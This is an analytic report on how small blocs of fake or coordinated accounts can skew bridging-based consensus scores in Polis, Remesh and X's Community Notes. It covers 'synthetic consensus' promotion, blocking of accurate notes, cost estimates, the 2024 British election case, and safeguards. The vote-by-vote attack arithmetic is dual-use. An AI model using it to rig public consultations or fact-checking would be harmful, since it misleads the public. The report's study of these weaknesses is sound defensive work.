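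Gelauff doesn't claim that the recalculated numbers are better. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Groups* likewise says that there is no one right way to detect opinion groups, and that k-means is an old method that can find only a limited range of patterns. The mismatch comes from the order in which votes arrived and the software processed them. Random starting points don't explain it, since six different ones gave identical groupings in 97.8 per cent of cases. Polis's exported data contain only the final state, so Gelauff could not reconstruct the reported groups from them.

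This makes a suspected attack harder to investigate. An organiser cannot recover the result Polis would have given without the suspicious accounts by deleting them from the export and rerunning the analysis. The best available check is to cluster the final votes from scratch, once with the accounts and once without, and compare the results. Gelauff recommends that organisers do their own analysis after closing a conversation anyway, partly so that they can clean the data first.

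The choice of clustering method can have a large effect on individual scores. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues recomputed group-aware consensus for a Polis conversation with 371 statements. When they used the groups that Polis had assigned, their scores matched the official ones almost exactly. When they clustered the same votes themselves, following the Polis method as closely as they could, the ranking stayed broadly similar, but at least one score moved by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of clustering method can therefore move a score about as far as a successful attack does in the running example, where recognition of the bloc as a third group moves A's score by 0.57.

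Blair and colleagues applied group-aware consensus to 2,836 approval ballots from the 2007 French presidential election, on which each voter could support any number of the 12 candidates. François Bayrou, a centrist, had the widest support, at 47 per cent, and his supporters came from across the political range. Group-aware consensus ranked him 11th, although a score meant to find common ground should put him at or near the top. It ranked Arlette Laguiller first, though she had less support and a less varied set of supporters. Blair and colleagues attribute Bayrou's rank to the particular groups that the clustering produced. Because the score multiplies the groups' approval rates, a low rate in one group is enough to give a candidate a low score.

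These voters were never taking part in a Polis conversation, so no one was attacking their ballots through Polis. The case still suggests that a bloc might not need a group of its own if it could shift the boundaries between the groups of honest voters, although it would be difficult to control where those boundaries ended up.

Missing votes make the groups even less reliable. Because the French ballots were complete, Blair and colleagues could hide some votes and see how much the ranking changed. When they hid votes at random, the ranking by group-aware consensus got noticeably worse once fewer than half were left. When they imitated the way Polis picks statements to show, the ranking from a small share of the votes was negatively correlated with the full ranking, so statements near the top of one tended to be near the bottom of the other. On three smaller sets of ballots, with 60 to 82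 voters each, missing votes affected the score less.

In real conversations, the share of possible votes that people cast falls in the range where the problems appeared. The median was 15.5 per cent in a public collection of Polis data. In the 2023 exercise, the share was about 3 per cent across all submitted statements, and would have been at most 14 per cent even if every vote had gone to the 275 statements that survived moderation. However, Blair and colleagues clustered the votes in a single step, whereas Polis updates its groups during the conversation. They did not test whether updating makes the groups more or less stable.

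### Groups fixed in advance

A bloc can't become a new group if the organisers have already defined the groups, as they typically do on the dialogue platform Remesh. In a peacebuilding project, the groups might be Israelis and Palestinians. According to Blair and colleagues, Remesh scores a statement by its lowest approval rate in any group, whereas Polis would multiply the rates.

The two rules can rank statements differently even when all votes are honest. Suppose 100 people are split into groups of 70 and 30, and 60 of them approve a statement. If 60 per cent of each group approve, the Remesh score is 0.60 and the Polis score (without smoothing) is 0.36. If 30 people in each group approve, the approval rates are 43 per cent in the larger group and 100 per cent in the smaller one, so the Remesh score falls to 0.43 and the Polis score rises to 0.43. For a given number of approvals, Remesh's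 minimum rule gives the highest score when all groups have equal approval rates, while Polis's product rule does so when they have equal numbers of approvers.

Under the minimum rule, the simplest attack is to lie about which group one belongs to. If the ten accounts in the running example all claim to be in the smaller camp, support for A there falls from 32 of 40 to 32 of 50, and A's score drops from 0.80 to 0.64. B stays at 0.50 because its approval in the larger camp hasn't changed. To promote B, the bloc would have to put six accounts in the larger camp and four in the smaller, which would raise B only to 0.55. The bloc can't lower A and raise B equally well, and A stays ahead in either case.

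That is much better than the 0.05 under Polis, but it depends on group size. If the organisers also list a group with only ten real members, eight of whom support A, the bloc can join it and bring A down to 8 of 20, or 0.40. If almost nobody chooses a category such as "Other", the bloc could join it and make up nearly the whole group. Organisers can reduce the risk by avoiding very small groups, though this protects fewer minorities, or by checking membership against records that participants don't fill in themselves.

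Groups fixed in advance can also miss the disagreement on an issue. Age or nationality may have little to do with how people want a chatbot to handle medical questions. If so, a high minimum agreement rate across those groups is little evidence that opponents on the issue agree. Polis derives its groups from the votes to avoid this problem, but this also gives a bloc the chance to create a group.

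### Scores that use many groupings

Blair and colleagues propose a way to derive groups from the votes without relying on a single grouping. Each statement splits the participants into people who approve it and people who don't. Their method scores statement x by measuring how well x does across each of these splits and averaging the results.

They recommend two ways to score a single split that divides participants into shares w and 1 − w, with approval rates a₁ and a₂ for x. The first, pairwise disagreement, is 4w(1 − w)a₁a₂. Averaging it over all the splits is equivalent to adding up how often each pair of people who approve x disagrees on other statements. The second, the p-mean, is a family of averages of a₁ and a₂. In most tests they used its strictest version, which takes the lower of the two rates, as Remesh does.

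Both scores ranked Bayrou first in the 2007 data and stayed close to their full-data rankings when Blair and colleagues hid votes, including when they imitated Polis's own selection of statements. This is good evidence that the scores cope with missing votes, but the researchers did not test whether the scores resist attack. Their mathematical guarantees for incomplete data assume that the chance of someone voting on a statement depends on the statement, not the person, and accounts that vote according to a plan break that assumption. Blair and colleagues also point out that their method treats strategic voting and real disagreement alike.

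For a rough comparison using the formulas, suppose that in the running example all the other statements split people exactly by camp, and the bloc votes with the smaller camp on them. If the score is the lower of the two rates, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.50. Under pairwise disagreement, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.30. Voting alike on these statements does not make the bloc a group, so neither score collapses to 0.05.

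The bloc would need statements that it alone approves. On each split these statements create, its ten accounts make up one whole side. None of them supports A, so A scores zero under either method, while B scores 0.50 under the lower-rate method and 0.17 under pairwise disagreement. B overtakes A once such statements make up more than 22 per cent of the total under the lower-rate method, or more than 56 per cent under pairwise disagreement. The second threshold is higher because the factor w(1 − w) gives lopsided splits less weight. Pairwise disagreement therefore looks considerably harder to attack in this way, although a single worked example isn't enough to be sure.

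An attacker would have to get all those statements past the moderators. Blair and colleagues rely on moderation to remove off-topic statements that would create irrelevant splits. They also suggest giving less weight to statements that people or a language model judge to be off-topic or platitudes. Both measures would help against a bloc, but they would also give more power to whoever makes those judgements.

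### Detecting a bloc

Creating extra accounts in an open Polis conversation takes almost no effort. By default, people can vote without logging in, and Polis recognises them by a cookie, a small file in their browser. The Computational Democracy Project's *Identity* states that an anonymous participant can vote an unlimited number of times by using incognito windows. In Gelauff's data, the median participant cast 28 votes in a first session of about four minutes. At that pace, casting the seven votes an account needs to be counted takes a minute, so one person could set up ten accounts by hand in about ten minutes. Voting on every statement from all ten accounts would take around three hours in a conversation with 128 statements, the median number, or much less with a script.

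Organisers can make fake accounts harder to use by requiring a Facebook or Twitter login, which slows their creation somewhat, by sending each invited person a single-use link, or by connecting Polis to an existing list of members. *What we think about Polis* argues that vulnerability to fake accounts keeps Polis from growing beyond trusted communities that receive a specific link. The @agoracitizen.network developers who published it were planning a platform with stronger identity checks, so they had a reason to stress the point, but the Polis makers' own description of incognito voting supports them.

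The Computational Democracy Project replies that many ways of gaming Polis "would be trivial to detect in the underlying data", and that most organisations need not worry about it. The first claim is plausible for crude attacks, because the export lists the time, voter and statement for every vote. An analyst can therefore look for accounts that vote identically, arrive in a burst or answer faster than anyone could read.

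The attacks that do the most damage in the worked example are also the easiest to detect. To form a separate group, a bloc has to vote alike, differ from everybody else on many statements, and preferably vote on nearly all of them. A bloc that copies the smaller camp and departs from it on only a few statements is much harder to find, but it takes A only to 0.50. This trade-off gives organisers some protection if they check the data before publishing. The protection is weaker when votes are sparse, because a well-hidden bloc can then outvote the few real participants who saw a statement.

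Organisers who find a group of accounts with nearly identical votes still have to decide what to do about it. Ten members of a disability organisation who discussed the statements beforehand might vote this way, and a platform built to protect minorities should not discard their votes for that. Voting records alone often can't distinguish these members from one person using ten browser windows. Login records or single-use links would help, but organisers have to set them up before voting starts.

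There seems to be no published account of an organised group rigging a Polis conversation. Gelauff dropped two of 271 cleaned datasets over concerns about the integrity of the votes, but did not describe what was wrong with them. The study was not designed to search for manipulation, so two out of 271 is not an estimate of how common it is. Participants without a login are also identified only by cookies in this data, and a careful attacker would look like several ordinary people.

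Some of the conversations were open and political enough to attract manipulation. The largest in Gelauff's collection, run in 2018 for the German left-wing movement Aufstehen, had more than 33,000 participants. In 2022 the Austrian citizens' assembly on climate put its draft ideas to the public in five Polis conversations, which drew over 5,000 people. Paice and Rausch report in *Creating an online conversation between a nation and a mini-public* that the organisers brought in members of the Polis team to help with security as well as analysis. They also relay the platform founders' caution that Polis is for informing discussion, not making decisions. The Austrian assembly used it that way and wrote its own recommendations, so an attacker would have gained little by manipulating the scores. *Gaming Consensus* measured attacks on a related kind of score in X's Community Notes, where the stakes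 are higher, and found that fewer than ten ratings could sometimes change the outcome.

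## How can a few accounts fake agreement between opposing camps?

A bloc that Polis treats as a separate group can lower other statements' scores, but it can't do much to raise the score of a statement that one of the real camps dislikes. To raise that statement's bridging score, the bloc needs votes that seem to come from that camp. Researchers have measured how hard this is on Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, whose scoring code and ratings are public.

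Contributors to Community Notes write short notes that add context to misleading posts. Other contributors rate each note "Helpful", "Somewhat Helpful" or "Not Helpful", and X uses a bridging score to decide which notes to show widely. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) introduced the scoring rule under the system's original name, and Meta now uses a version of it. *The Making of Community Notes* (Baxter, Coleman and colleagues, 2024), an interview with the team that built the system, describes the rule as naturally resistant to manipulation. The rule does resist the simplest attack, which is to pile up votes from one side.

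### How the score works

The rule predicts the rating that each person will give each note, counting "Helpful" as 1, "Somewhat Helpful" as 0.5 and "Not Helpful" as 0:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the overall average rating. The rater's intercept, i_u, is high for generous raters and low for harsh ones. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a single line of viewpoints with zero in the middle. Their product is positive when rater and note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's score is its intercept, i_n, which covers the approval that the other terms leave unexplained. X displays a note when its score passes about 0.40, subject to some further checks.

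The software estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, with a penalty that pulls every value towards zero. No one labels the raters by side. Meta's *Community Notes* explains the idea with three people who watch football videos. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes helpful, while Maria rates all five unhelpful, so Alex and Harshita probably share a view of football that Maria doesn't.

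The running example shows how scoring treats one-sided support. The camp of 60 is at +0.5 on the viewpoint line and the camp of 40 is at −0.5, with μ and every rater's intercept set to 0.17. Subtracting both from each rating leaves 0.66 for "Helpful" and −0.34 for "Not Helpful". If the raters' numbers stay fixed, scoring a note amounts to drawing the best straight line through a chart of these adjusted ratings against viewpoint. The slope of that line is the note's factor, and its height where viewpoint is zero is the note's score.

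Suppose everyone in the larger camp rates a note "Helpful" and everyone in the smaller camp rates it "Not Helpful". The line rises from −0.34 on one side to 0.66 on the other and crosses the middle at 0.16. (Like the other worked examples here, this one leaves out the penalties.) The note has 60 per cent approval, but the slope accounts for the larger camp's support, so the score stays far below 0.40. Adding supporters in the larger camp, whether ten or ten thousand, would not move the line.

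With the camps placed this way, the score equals the average of their two approval rates minus 0.34, so a note needs an average above 74 per cent to pass. If 80 per cent of each camp rates a note "Helpful", it scores 0.46 and passes.

If 54 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 rate a note "Helpful", it scores 0.36 and narrowly misses the threshold. If the bloc of ten then rates it "Helpful", the result depends on the viewpoints the software has assigned to those ten accounts.

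| Apparent viewpoint of the ten accounts | Score |
|---|---|
| No bloc | 0.36 |
| All in the larger camp | 0.37 |
| Five in each camp | 0.39 |
| All neutral | 0.39 |
| All in the smaller camp | 0.41 |

The note is displayed only in the last arrangement. This score gives both camps equal weight, so ten votes count for more in the smaller one. The same ten votes would raise the note's overall approval only from 74 to 76 per cent.

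### Manufacturing a viewpoint

A rater's position on the line depends only on past ratings, so someone can fake a position by choosing which ratings to give. This is the premise of *Gaming Consensus*, which researchers from Stanford University and X presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026. They use the term "synthetic consensus" for when one person builds up rating records on several accounts so that they seem to belong to people with different views, then uses them all to support the same note.

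The researchers used the data X had released up to January 2025, which contained 126.9 million ratings of 1.85 million notes. About 60 per cent of the ratings were "Helpful", but only 7.9 per cent of the notes had "Helpful" status.

The researchers first tested whether accounts could reach chosen positions. They gave 100 simulated accounts evenly spaced targets between −0.5 and 0.5, and had each rate 100 randomly chosen notes as someone with that viewpoint would. X releases its ratings with a 48-hour delay, so an attacker cannot calculate a new note's position as the ratings come in. The researchers instead used a small model to estimate the position from the note's text. When they added the simulated ratings to the real ones and reran the scoring, the accounts' positions ranged from −0.4 to 0.4. They ran the whole test offline, without changing any notes on X.

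Baxter, a member of the team behind the system and a co-author of *Gaming Consensus*, had argued in the 2024 interview that raters have "skin in the game" because their ratings help decide which notes appear, which gives them a reason to rate according to their real views. This is reasonable for people who care about all the notes they rate, but an attacker who cares about only one note loses very little by rating a hundred others as someone else would.

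### How many ratings it takes

The second test measured how many extra ratings would raise a note's score past 0.40. The researchers used notes less than two weeks old, because X locks the status of older ones. For each note, they added the rating that would raise the score most, recalculated, and repeated until the note passed. The table gives the share of notes that needed fewer than ten extra ratings, first for the range of positions that the simulated accounts had reached and then for the wider range found among real raters.

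| Note's starting score | Positions from −0.4 to 0.4 | Positions from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Below −0.05 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Below 0.13 (lowest quarter) | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Below 0.24 (lower half) | 7.0% | 10.7% |
| Below 0.40 (all that fell short) | 27.2% | 31.6% |

The paper's headline figure of 10.7 per cent is based on positions that the simulated accounts did not reach. The figure for positions they did reach is 7.0 per cent. Missing the ideal position slightly makes almost no difference. When the researchers shifted each position at random by up to 0.15, 99 per cent of notes needed at most one more rating.

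The rows are cumulative, so the vulnerable share of notes that started between 0.24 and 0.40 must exceed 27.2 per cent. Bad notes that almost everyone rejects aren't vulnerable, and most vulnerable notes already have a fair amount of support. The paper calls notes in the lower half "lower quality", but this refers to their scores. Some may be accurate notes on subjects that divide people, so 10.7 per cent isn't an estimate of how many false notes an attacker could get displayed.

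The researchers put the cost of manipulating one note at $30.50. This covers a month of phone service for ten accounts at $3 each, since X requires a verified phone number, and ten ratings at 5 cents each for the rater's time. It leaves out building the accounts' rating records, which would add $50 for 100 ratings per account at the same rate, unless somebody automated the job. An attacker could spread these costs by using the accounts on several notes. The accounts must also be at least six months old, so an attacker who didn't already have some would have to plan well ahead. Still, the total is far less than a company or a political campaign might pay to have a note displayed.

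These figures describe the core formula alone, without the other checks that X runs. The test also assumed that only the attacker was adding ratings. In practice, a note that goes on display attracts more raters and can lose its status again. Other simplifications make the attack look harder than it is. The researchers added the best rating at each step, which doesn't always find the smallest set of ratings that works. They also gave every fake account an average rater's intercept, but a "Helpful" rating counts for more when it comes from an account that has rated notes harshly in the past.

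There seems to be no documented case of synthetic consensus on the live Community Notes system. Known and simulated manipulation has more often aimed at removing notes. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a coordinated effort to do this during the 2024 British election, and *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations of such manipulation.

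### When "Not Helpful" raises the score

The straight-line picture also explains the paper's finding that a "Not Helpful" rating can raise a note's score. This can happen when the existing raters are bunched on one side and the new rater is further out on the same side.

Suppose ten people have rated a note, five of them at −0.6 and five at −0.4, and three in each five chose "Helpful". The best line is flat and gives a score of 0.26. Then an eleventh person, at −1, chooses "Not Helpful". To fit this low rating at the far left, the line tilts steeply upwards from left to right. Nobody near the middle or on the right has rated the note, so no ratings there keep the line low, and its height at zero, which is the score, rises to 0.66. If the eleventh person had chosen "Helpful", the line would have tilted the other way and the score would have dropped to about −0.01.

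The reasoning behind this isn't foolish. If the most extreme person on one side dislikes a note that milder people on that side are split over, people on the other side may well like it. But the formula then treats this guess as if it were support. The penalties make the effect smaller than in this example. The researchers found that "Not Helpful" does more for the score than "Helpful" when

s² < m(x − m) − (1 + 1/N)λ

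where m and s² are the mean and variance of the existing raters' positions, x is the new rater's position, N is the number of existing ratings and λ is the penalty on the note's factor. With m at −0.5 and x at −1, the right-hand side is a little under 0.25. The variance in the example is only 0.01.

The researchers describe such cases as rare, but the cases matter for audits because an organiser who checks only the accounts that praised a suspicious statement could miss the account that boosted it.

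### The safeguards and what they cost

A simple safeguard against that last problem is to require actual ratings from both sides. X will not display a note unless it has at least four "Helpful" ratings, and sometimes more, from raters on each side of zero. A note that only one side has rated therefore can't get through on a tilted line. The rule delays good notes, which have to wait for raters from both sides. It also does little against synthetic consensus, because the fake accounts have already taken up positions on both sides. X also rejects notes whose own factor is 0.5 or more from zero, according to *Two Fault Lines* (2026). That doesn't help much either, because fake support from the smaller camp flattens the line, which brings the note's factor closer to zero.

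Other safeguards are meant to detect blocs of coordinated raters. BetaNews' *X uses ‘robustness update’ to improve its flawed Community Notes system* (2025) reports that X extended its detection of coordinated contributors in May 2025. According to X's announcement, quoted by Social Media Today, when the software finds abnormal correlations between raters, their ratings no longer help a note reach "Helpful" status. In some cases X discards the ratings, and in others it recalculates the scores without them to see which notes change a lot. In a separate check, X leaves out the most active 0.1 per cent of raters, and a note that scores too low without them must collect more ratings.

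Both checks work best against accounts that someone uses repeatedly, because each new target adds to the evidence that they act together. Ten accounts that support one note and then stop leave much less evidence. As with Polis, the checks can also catch honest people, but this does limited harm on X because others can rate the note instead.

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose giving raters unequal influence. In the standard model, everyone's rating counts about equally towards a note's score after allowing for viewpoint. Their version multiplies the note's score by a weight for each rater. The weight is high if the rater's past ratings followed the notes' scores after allowing for viewpoint. They tested it on 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, with simulated blocs of 10 to 80 accounts that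 all rated chosen notes unhelpful. The weights reduced the movement in those notes' scores by 8 to 39 per cent, on a measure based on squared distances.

For this test, the researchers took real raters' accounts with established records and turned them against particular notes. Accounts built for synthetic consensus might do better. In the *Gaming Consensus* simulation, such accounts based their ratings on both a viewpoint and each note's estimated score, so they would probably look like conscientious raters and receive normal weight or more. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could build a reputation by rating honestly and then use it on a few targets.

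The main fix to come out of *Gaming Consensus* is population sample filtering, which X has deployed. Contributors can rate any note they come across, but X also uses notifications and a special feed to ask some of them to rate particular notes. The filter recalculates each note's score from these requested ratings alone. If the result differs from the ordinary score by more than a set margin, X does not give the note "Helpful" status.

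Asking only a sample of contributors about each note makes it much harder for an attacker to concentrate votes on a target. If X asks 1 per cent of contributors, an attacker needs on average 100 accounts for each one that gets asked, which raises the cost of accounts from $30 to $3,000. The attacker's influence then depends on their share of all contributors, which is tiny on X. Goyal and colleagues used data that included 412,381 people with more than ten ratings each, and even 1,000 fake accounts would be only about a quarter of 1 per cent of that number.

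The researchers expect the filter to reduce speed and access only slightly, because everyone can still rate everything. The filter depends on enough people answering the requests. Small samples vary by chance, so a strict margin will hold back some good notes, while a loose one will let some manipulated notes through. The paper doesn't measure how many notes remained vulnerable after X introduced the filter.

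Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, X's parent company, and another is a former intern there. This gave them a reason to present the repaired system favourably. The attack results still seem trustworthy, because they reflect badly on the employer and anyone can rerun them with public code and data. The account of the safeguards needs more caution, because the paper describes them without testing them.

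The researchers considered other repairs. Stricter identity checks would shut out some legitimate contributors, and puzzles to stop automated voting would slow everyone down. A higher threshold would keep more good notes off the site. If each rater had a position in several dimensions instead of on one line, the software might treat differences in taste, such as a liking for humour, as divisions that a note should bridge.

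### Using the score in an AI exercise

This score depends on long voting records, which an exercise on AI behaviour that borrowed it would lack at the start. Community Notes had the same problem when it began in 2021 with about 500 people. Baxter and colleagues recall that a note then simply needed 84 per cent "Helpful" ratings. The team had to collect enough data to test a bridging rule before it found one that worked.

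Participants in the 2023 exercise cast about 38 votes each. Goyal and colleagues explain that the penalties keep a new rater's position close to zero until there are enough ratings to move it, so the software treats newcomers as neutral. If everyone were at zero, the score would just be an average. Suppose 80 per cent of participants belong to one camp, all of them approve a statement, and everyone else rejects it. The statement scores 0.16 if the camps are correctly placed at +0.5 and −0.5, but it scores 0.46 and passes if everyone is at zero. After 38 votes, most positions would lie between zero and their correct values, so the minority would have only part of the protection the rule is supposed to give.

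An attacker also needs less preparation when records are short. In the running example, ten neutral accounts raised the note's score from 0.36 to 0.39, and fifteen would have raised it past 0.40. New accounts start neutral, so they can do this without building a record, as long as the software has already placed the real participants in their camps.

Weighting people by their track record would help less than it does on X. Goyal and colleagues randomly split each person's ratings in half and measured how closely the ratings in each half followed the notes' scores. The correlation between the two halves was 0.89 for people with more than 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for people with 20 to 50, the range a typical participant in 2023 would fall into.

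Population sampling also works less well with only a few hundred participants, because it relies on the bloc being a tiny part of the whole. Ten accounts among 110 will make up about 9 per cent of any random sample. A small bloc might also affect the line of viewpoints itself, which the software works out from everybody's votes. Ten accounts could not do that on X. As with Polis's groups, the risk is greatest where the real participants mostly agree, because the bloc could then become the main source of disagreement. The line would then run between the bloc and everyone else, and the bloc's support for a statement would look like agreement across a divide. Nobody seems to have tested whether this happens.

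The attack on Community Notes works because people choose which notes to rate. Organisers can make such an attack harder by having software pick each participant's statements at random, which keeps a bloc's share of the votes on any statement close to its share of the participants. Ten accounts among 1,000 participants would then cast about 1 per cent of the votes on each statement. If they could instead go straight to a statement with 34 real votes, the 2023 average, they would cast ten of its 44 votes. Random assignment needs a cap on votes per person, because otherwise an account can keep voting until its target comes up.

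An exercise can also keep its votes private until it closes, which X doesn't do. An attacker would then have to guess how the camps divide, though that might not be difficult on many questions about chatbots. But most exercises finish on a fixed date. A manipulated note on X attracts new raters once it is displayed, and they can vote it down, whereas a statement in a published list of principles gets no further votes, so the organisers have to find the bloc before they publish.

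## How can a minority block what most people on both sides accept?

Raters can vote down a manipulated note after X displays it, but they can do the same to an accurate one. Keeping an accurate note off the site usually takes fewer votes than getting a bad one displayed, because a note needs agreement from every side and any one side can withhold it.

X, then called Twitter, adopted such a rule in March 2022. The company told users that notes now had to be "rated helpful by enough people from different points of view", in an announcement reproduced in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026). Before that, overall approval had been enough.

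In the running example, a note passes if the two camps' approval rates average more than 74 per cent. Suppose all 60 people in the larger camp rate a note "Helpful" and 21 of the 40 in the smaller camp rate it "Not Helpful". The average is just under 74 per cent, so the note fails, although 79 of the 100 participants approve of it. Under majority voting, 50 people would have to reject the note to block it. The 21 can block it only because they all belong to one camp. If the rejections came evenly from both camps, the note would score about 0.45 and pass.

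A bloc can supply the refusals needed to block a note. The table compares two notes that start equally far from the threshold of 0.40. About 80 per cent of each camp approves of the first note, and about 68 per cent approves of the second.

| Aim | Starting score | Accounts needed in the smaller camp | Accounts needed in the larger camp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the first note | 0.46 | 8 | 11 |
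| Promote the second note | 0.34 | 24 | 38 |

Blocking a note here takes about a third as many accounts as promoting one, because when an approval rate is above 50 per cent, each disapproval moves it further than each approval does. Partisans also do not need to disguise their views to block a note, because they can vote it down from whatever position the software has already assigned them.

*Gaming Consensus* tested this on real notes and found that, under the core formula, a handful of hostile ratings was enough to push many displayed notes below the threshold. X has a small safeguard that lets some displayed notes keep their status unless they fall below 0.39, which would raise the number of accounts in the first row from eight to nine. Another of X's rules helps the attacker. Raters can add tags to explain a "Not Helpful" rating, such as missing or unreliable sources, and a note that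 collects many such tags needs a score of 0.50 instead of 0.40. A bloc that could supply enough tags would not have to lower the first note's score.

### Simulated attacks on helpful notes

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* examines a more ambitious attack, suppressing a whole class of notes. The researchers used simulated raters because nobody knows for certain which real notes are helpful or which real raters are honest.

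The researchers gave each simulated note a true helpfulness and a position on the line of viewpoints, and each rater a true generosity and a position. A rater was more likely to rate a note "Helpful" when the note was more helpful, the rater was more generous, or their viewpoints were closer. The researchers tuned this process until the mix of ratings matched X's. In the main tests, 10,750 raters gave 1.84 million ratings to 20,000 notes, in a pattern copied from X's data. The researchers then ran X's published code on the ratings and compared the notes it selected with the ones that deserved selection.

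Even with only honest raters, the code missed far more helpful notes when ratings were sparse. It missed 1.3 per cent of them when 2,000 raters each rated all of 2,000 notes, and 30 to 40 per cent in the baseline, which had a realistic, sparse pattern of ratings. The baseline notes also varied more in quality, so sparse ratings may not explain the whole difference. The notes the code published were on average only about 1 per cent less helpful than those that deserved publication, but the notes it held back were about 53 per cent more helpful than those that deserved to be held back.

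The researchers then added two kinds of bad rater. Indiscriminate bad raters rated honestly except on notes that deserved publication, where they swapped "Helpful" and "Not Helpful". When about 12 per cent of raters did this every time, the code published none of the helpful notes, and everything it did publish was unhelpful.

Coordinated bad raters made the same swap, but only for helpful notes on one side of the viewpoint line. This began to harm those notes' chances of publication once about 5 per cent of raters were bad, and at about 20 per cent the code suppressed every one that deserved publication. The share of the targeted side's notes that the code published fell from around 20 per cent to around 1 per cent, while the other side's share rose slightly. Total suppression takes more bad raters this way, but a political faction would probably prefer this method because it removes corrections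 from the faction's own posts and keeps those on its opponents' posts.

X's code filters out raters as unreliable if fewer than two thirds of their ratings match the final outcomes. The filter caught nearly all the indiscriminate bad raters while they were few. Once they made up about 12 per cent of raters, they began to change the outcomes, so their ratings matched and the filter let them through. In the coordinated attacks, most of the raters it removed were honest. Switching the filter off made little difference to the results.

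The often-quoted range of 5 to 20 per cent comes from varying how polarised the honest raters were and which notes they rated. Coordinated bad raters had to make up between 5 and 19 per cent of the population to suppress nine tenths of their targets. Fewer were needed when the honest raters were polarised or mostly rated notes from one side, whether their own or the other. The system was most resistant when people rated notes regardless of viewpoint, which is another argument for assigning statements at random.

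### How far the simulation applies to X

Truong and colleagues based their simulation on data from 1.15 million raters, so 20 per cent would be about 230,000 accounts, which few organisations could recruit. But they spread the bad raters across the notes at random, whereas real raters choose what to rate. The average simulated note had 92 ratings, and 20 per cent of those is about 18, so a bloc targeting one note needs closer to 18 accounts than to 230,000.

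The simulation also left out most of the checks that X has added to the core formula. These would probably help less against blocking than against promotion, because most of them work by withholding "Helpful" status. Population sample filtering, for instance, can stop a bad note with fake support, but it doesn't restore a good note that a bloc has voted down. Detecting coordinated raters could help against both. Social Media Today took X's 2025 announcement to mean that the software would count a coordinated group as a single user, whether it voted for or against a note, but X's own wording covers only ratings that help a note reach "Helpful" status. Discarding suspicious ratings, as X sometimes does, would also protect against blocking.

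Some evidence from real ratings supports the simulation's general conclusion. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, ran X's code on the public record of about 184 million ratings. About 20 per cent of contributors supplied 80 per cent of the ratings, and the most active were considerably more polarised than the rest. When the researchers removed very active raters and recalculated, the set of displayed notes changed substantially, and whether a note appeared often depended on a few dozen people. This shows that a group far smaller than 5 per cent of all raters can affect real outcomes if its members rate enough notes, though it doesn't show that those people were acting together or in bad faith.

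### The 2024 British election

Indicator uncovered the best documented attempt at blocking on the live system, from the 2024 British general election. It involved five accounts and 84 posts. Some of the posts came from Rishi Sunak, who was prime minister at the time, and the rest from other accounts linked to the Conservatives or to people standing for the party.

The accounts regularly wrote "No Note Needed" notes, which tell other contributors that a post isn't misleading, and sometimes used identical wording. They voted against 97 per cent of the corrective notes on the same posts. Two were active almost only during the election. The shared wording is probably the strongest sign of coordination, since committed Conservatives acting separately might also have rejected nearly every correction to their party's posts.

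According to Indicator, notes on the 84 posts lost their visible status more often than usual. The five accounts plausibly contributed, since in the running example five accounts in the smaller camp can bring down a note that starts as high as 0.44. But the prime minister's posts during a campaign would draw hostile ratings from many other people, so the five accounts may not have caused all of the extra losses. The five accounts also failed to remove some notes, and some of their objections were correct.

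Nobody has established who ran the accounts. They could have belonged to party staff, to unconnected supporters who had found one another online, or to one person. Neither the Conservatives nor Labour nor X answered Indicator's questions before publication.

### Attack or backlash

Displayed notes often disappear without any known attack. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2 per cent later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if they were on political or health posts, or on posts by accounts with many followers. Notes on posts by right-leaning authors were less likely to disappear, which makes the losses on the Conservative posts a little more striking, although the two studies measured different things.

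Displaying a note seems to change how people rate it. Notes received 39 per cent more ratings as soon as they appeared, and the increase was 90 per cent for notes that later disappeared. Most of the new ratings were favourable, but raters whose history was opposed to the note writer's became more hostile. Although they supplied only about 8 per cent of the ratings in the four hours before and after display, a bridging score gives weight to their support. When Chuai and colleagues reran the scoring without the ratings these opponents gave after display, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

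Chuai and colleagues conclude that the losses had more to do with polarised or strategic rating than with the quality of the notes. That may be right, but the test is weaker than it looks, because leaving out the people most likely to object would raise the score of almost any contested note. Chance will also have played a part, since X displays a note when its score first crosses the threshold, and some notes cross it on a lucky run of early ratings. In other cases, opponents may not have seen the note until it was displayed. If they then sincerely reject it, the note never had the agreement that the rule requires, and the rule is working as intended. Chuai and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't separate individual bias, partisan disagreement and coordinated manipulation.

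Ordinary disagreement can block a correction even when the facts are easy to check. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts on X claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in one update. In fact, an automated news feed had loaded the candidates' totals in two batches a minute apart, and Pratt had gained 21,870 votes across them, more than either main rival. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta (2026) found 60 notes on 29 posts that made the claim. Fifty-one of the notes corrected it, but X displayed none of them. The notes had plenty of ratings, but the raters disagreed. DiResta describes party-line disagreement as a potential veto on basic fact-checks and does not allege an organised campaign. In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks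 in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) examined 1.9 million notes together with data on political positions in 13 countries. They attribute the shortage of notes on divisive posts to the rule for displaying notes.

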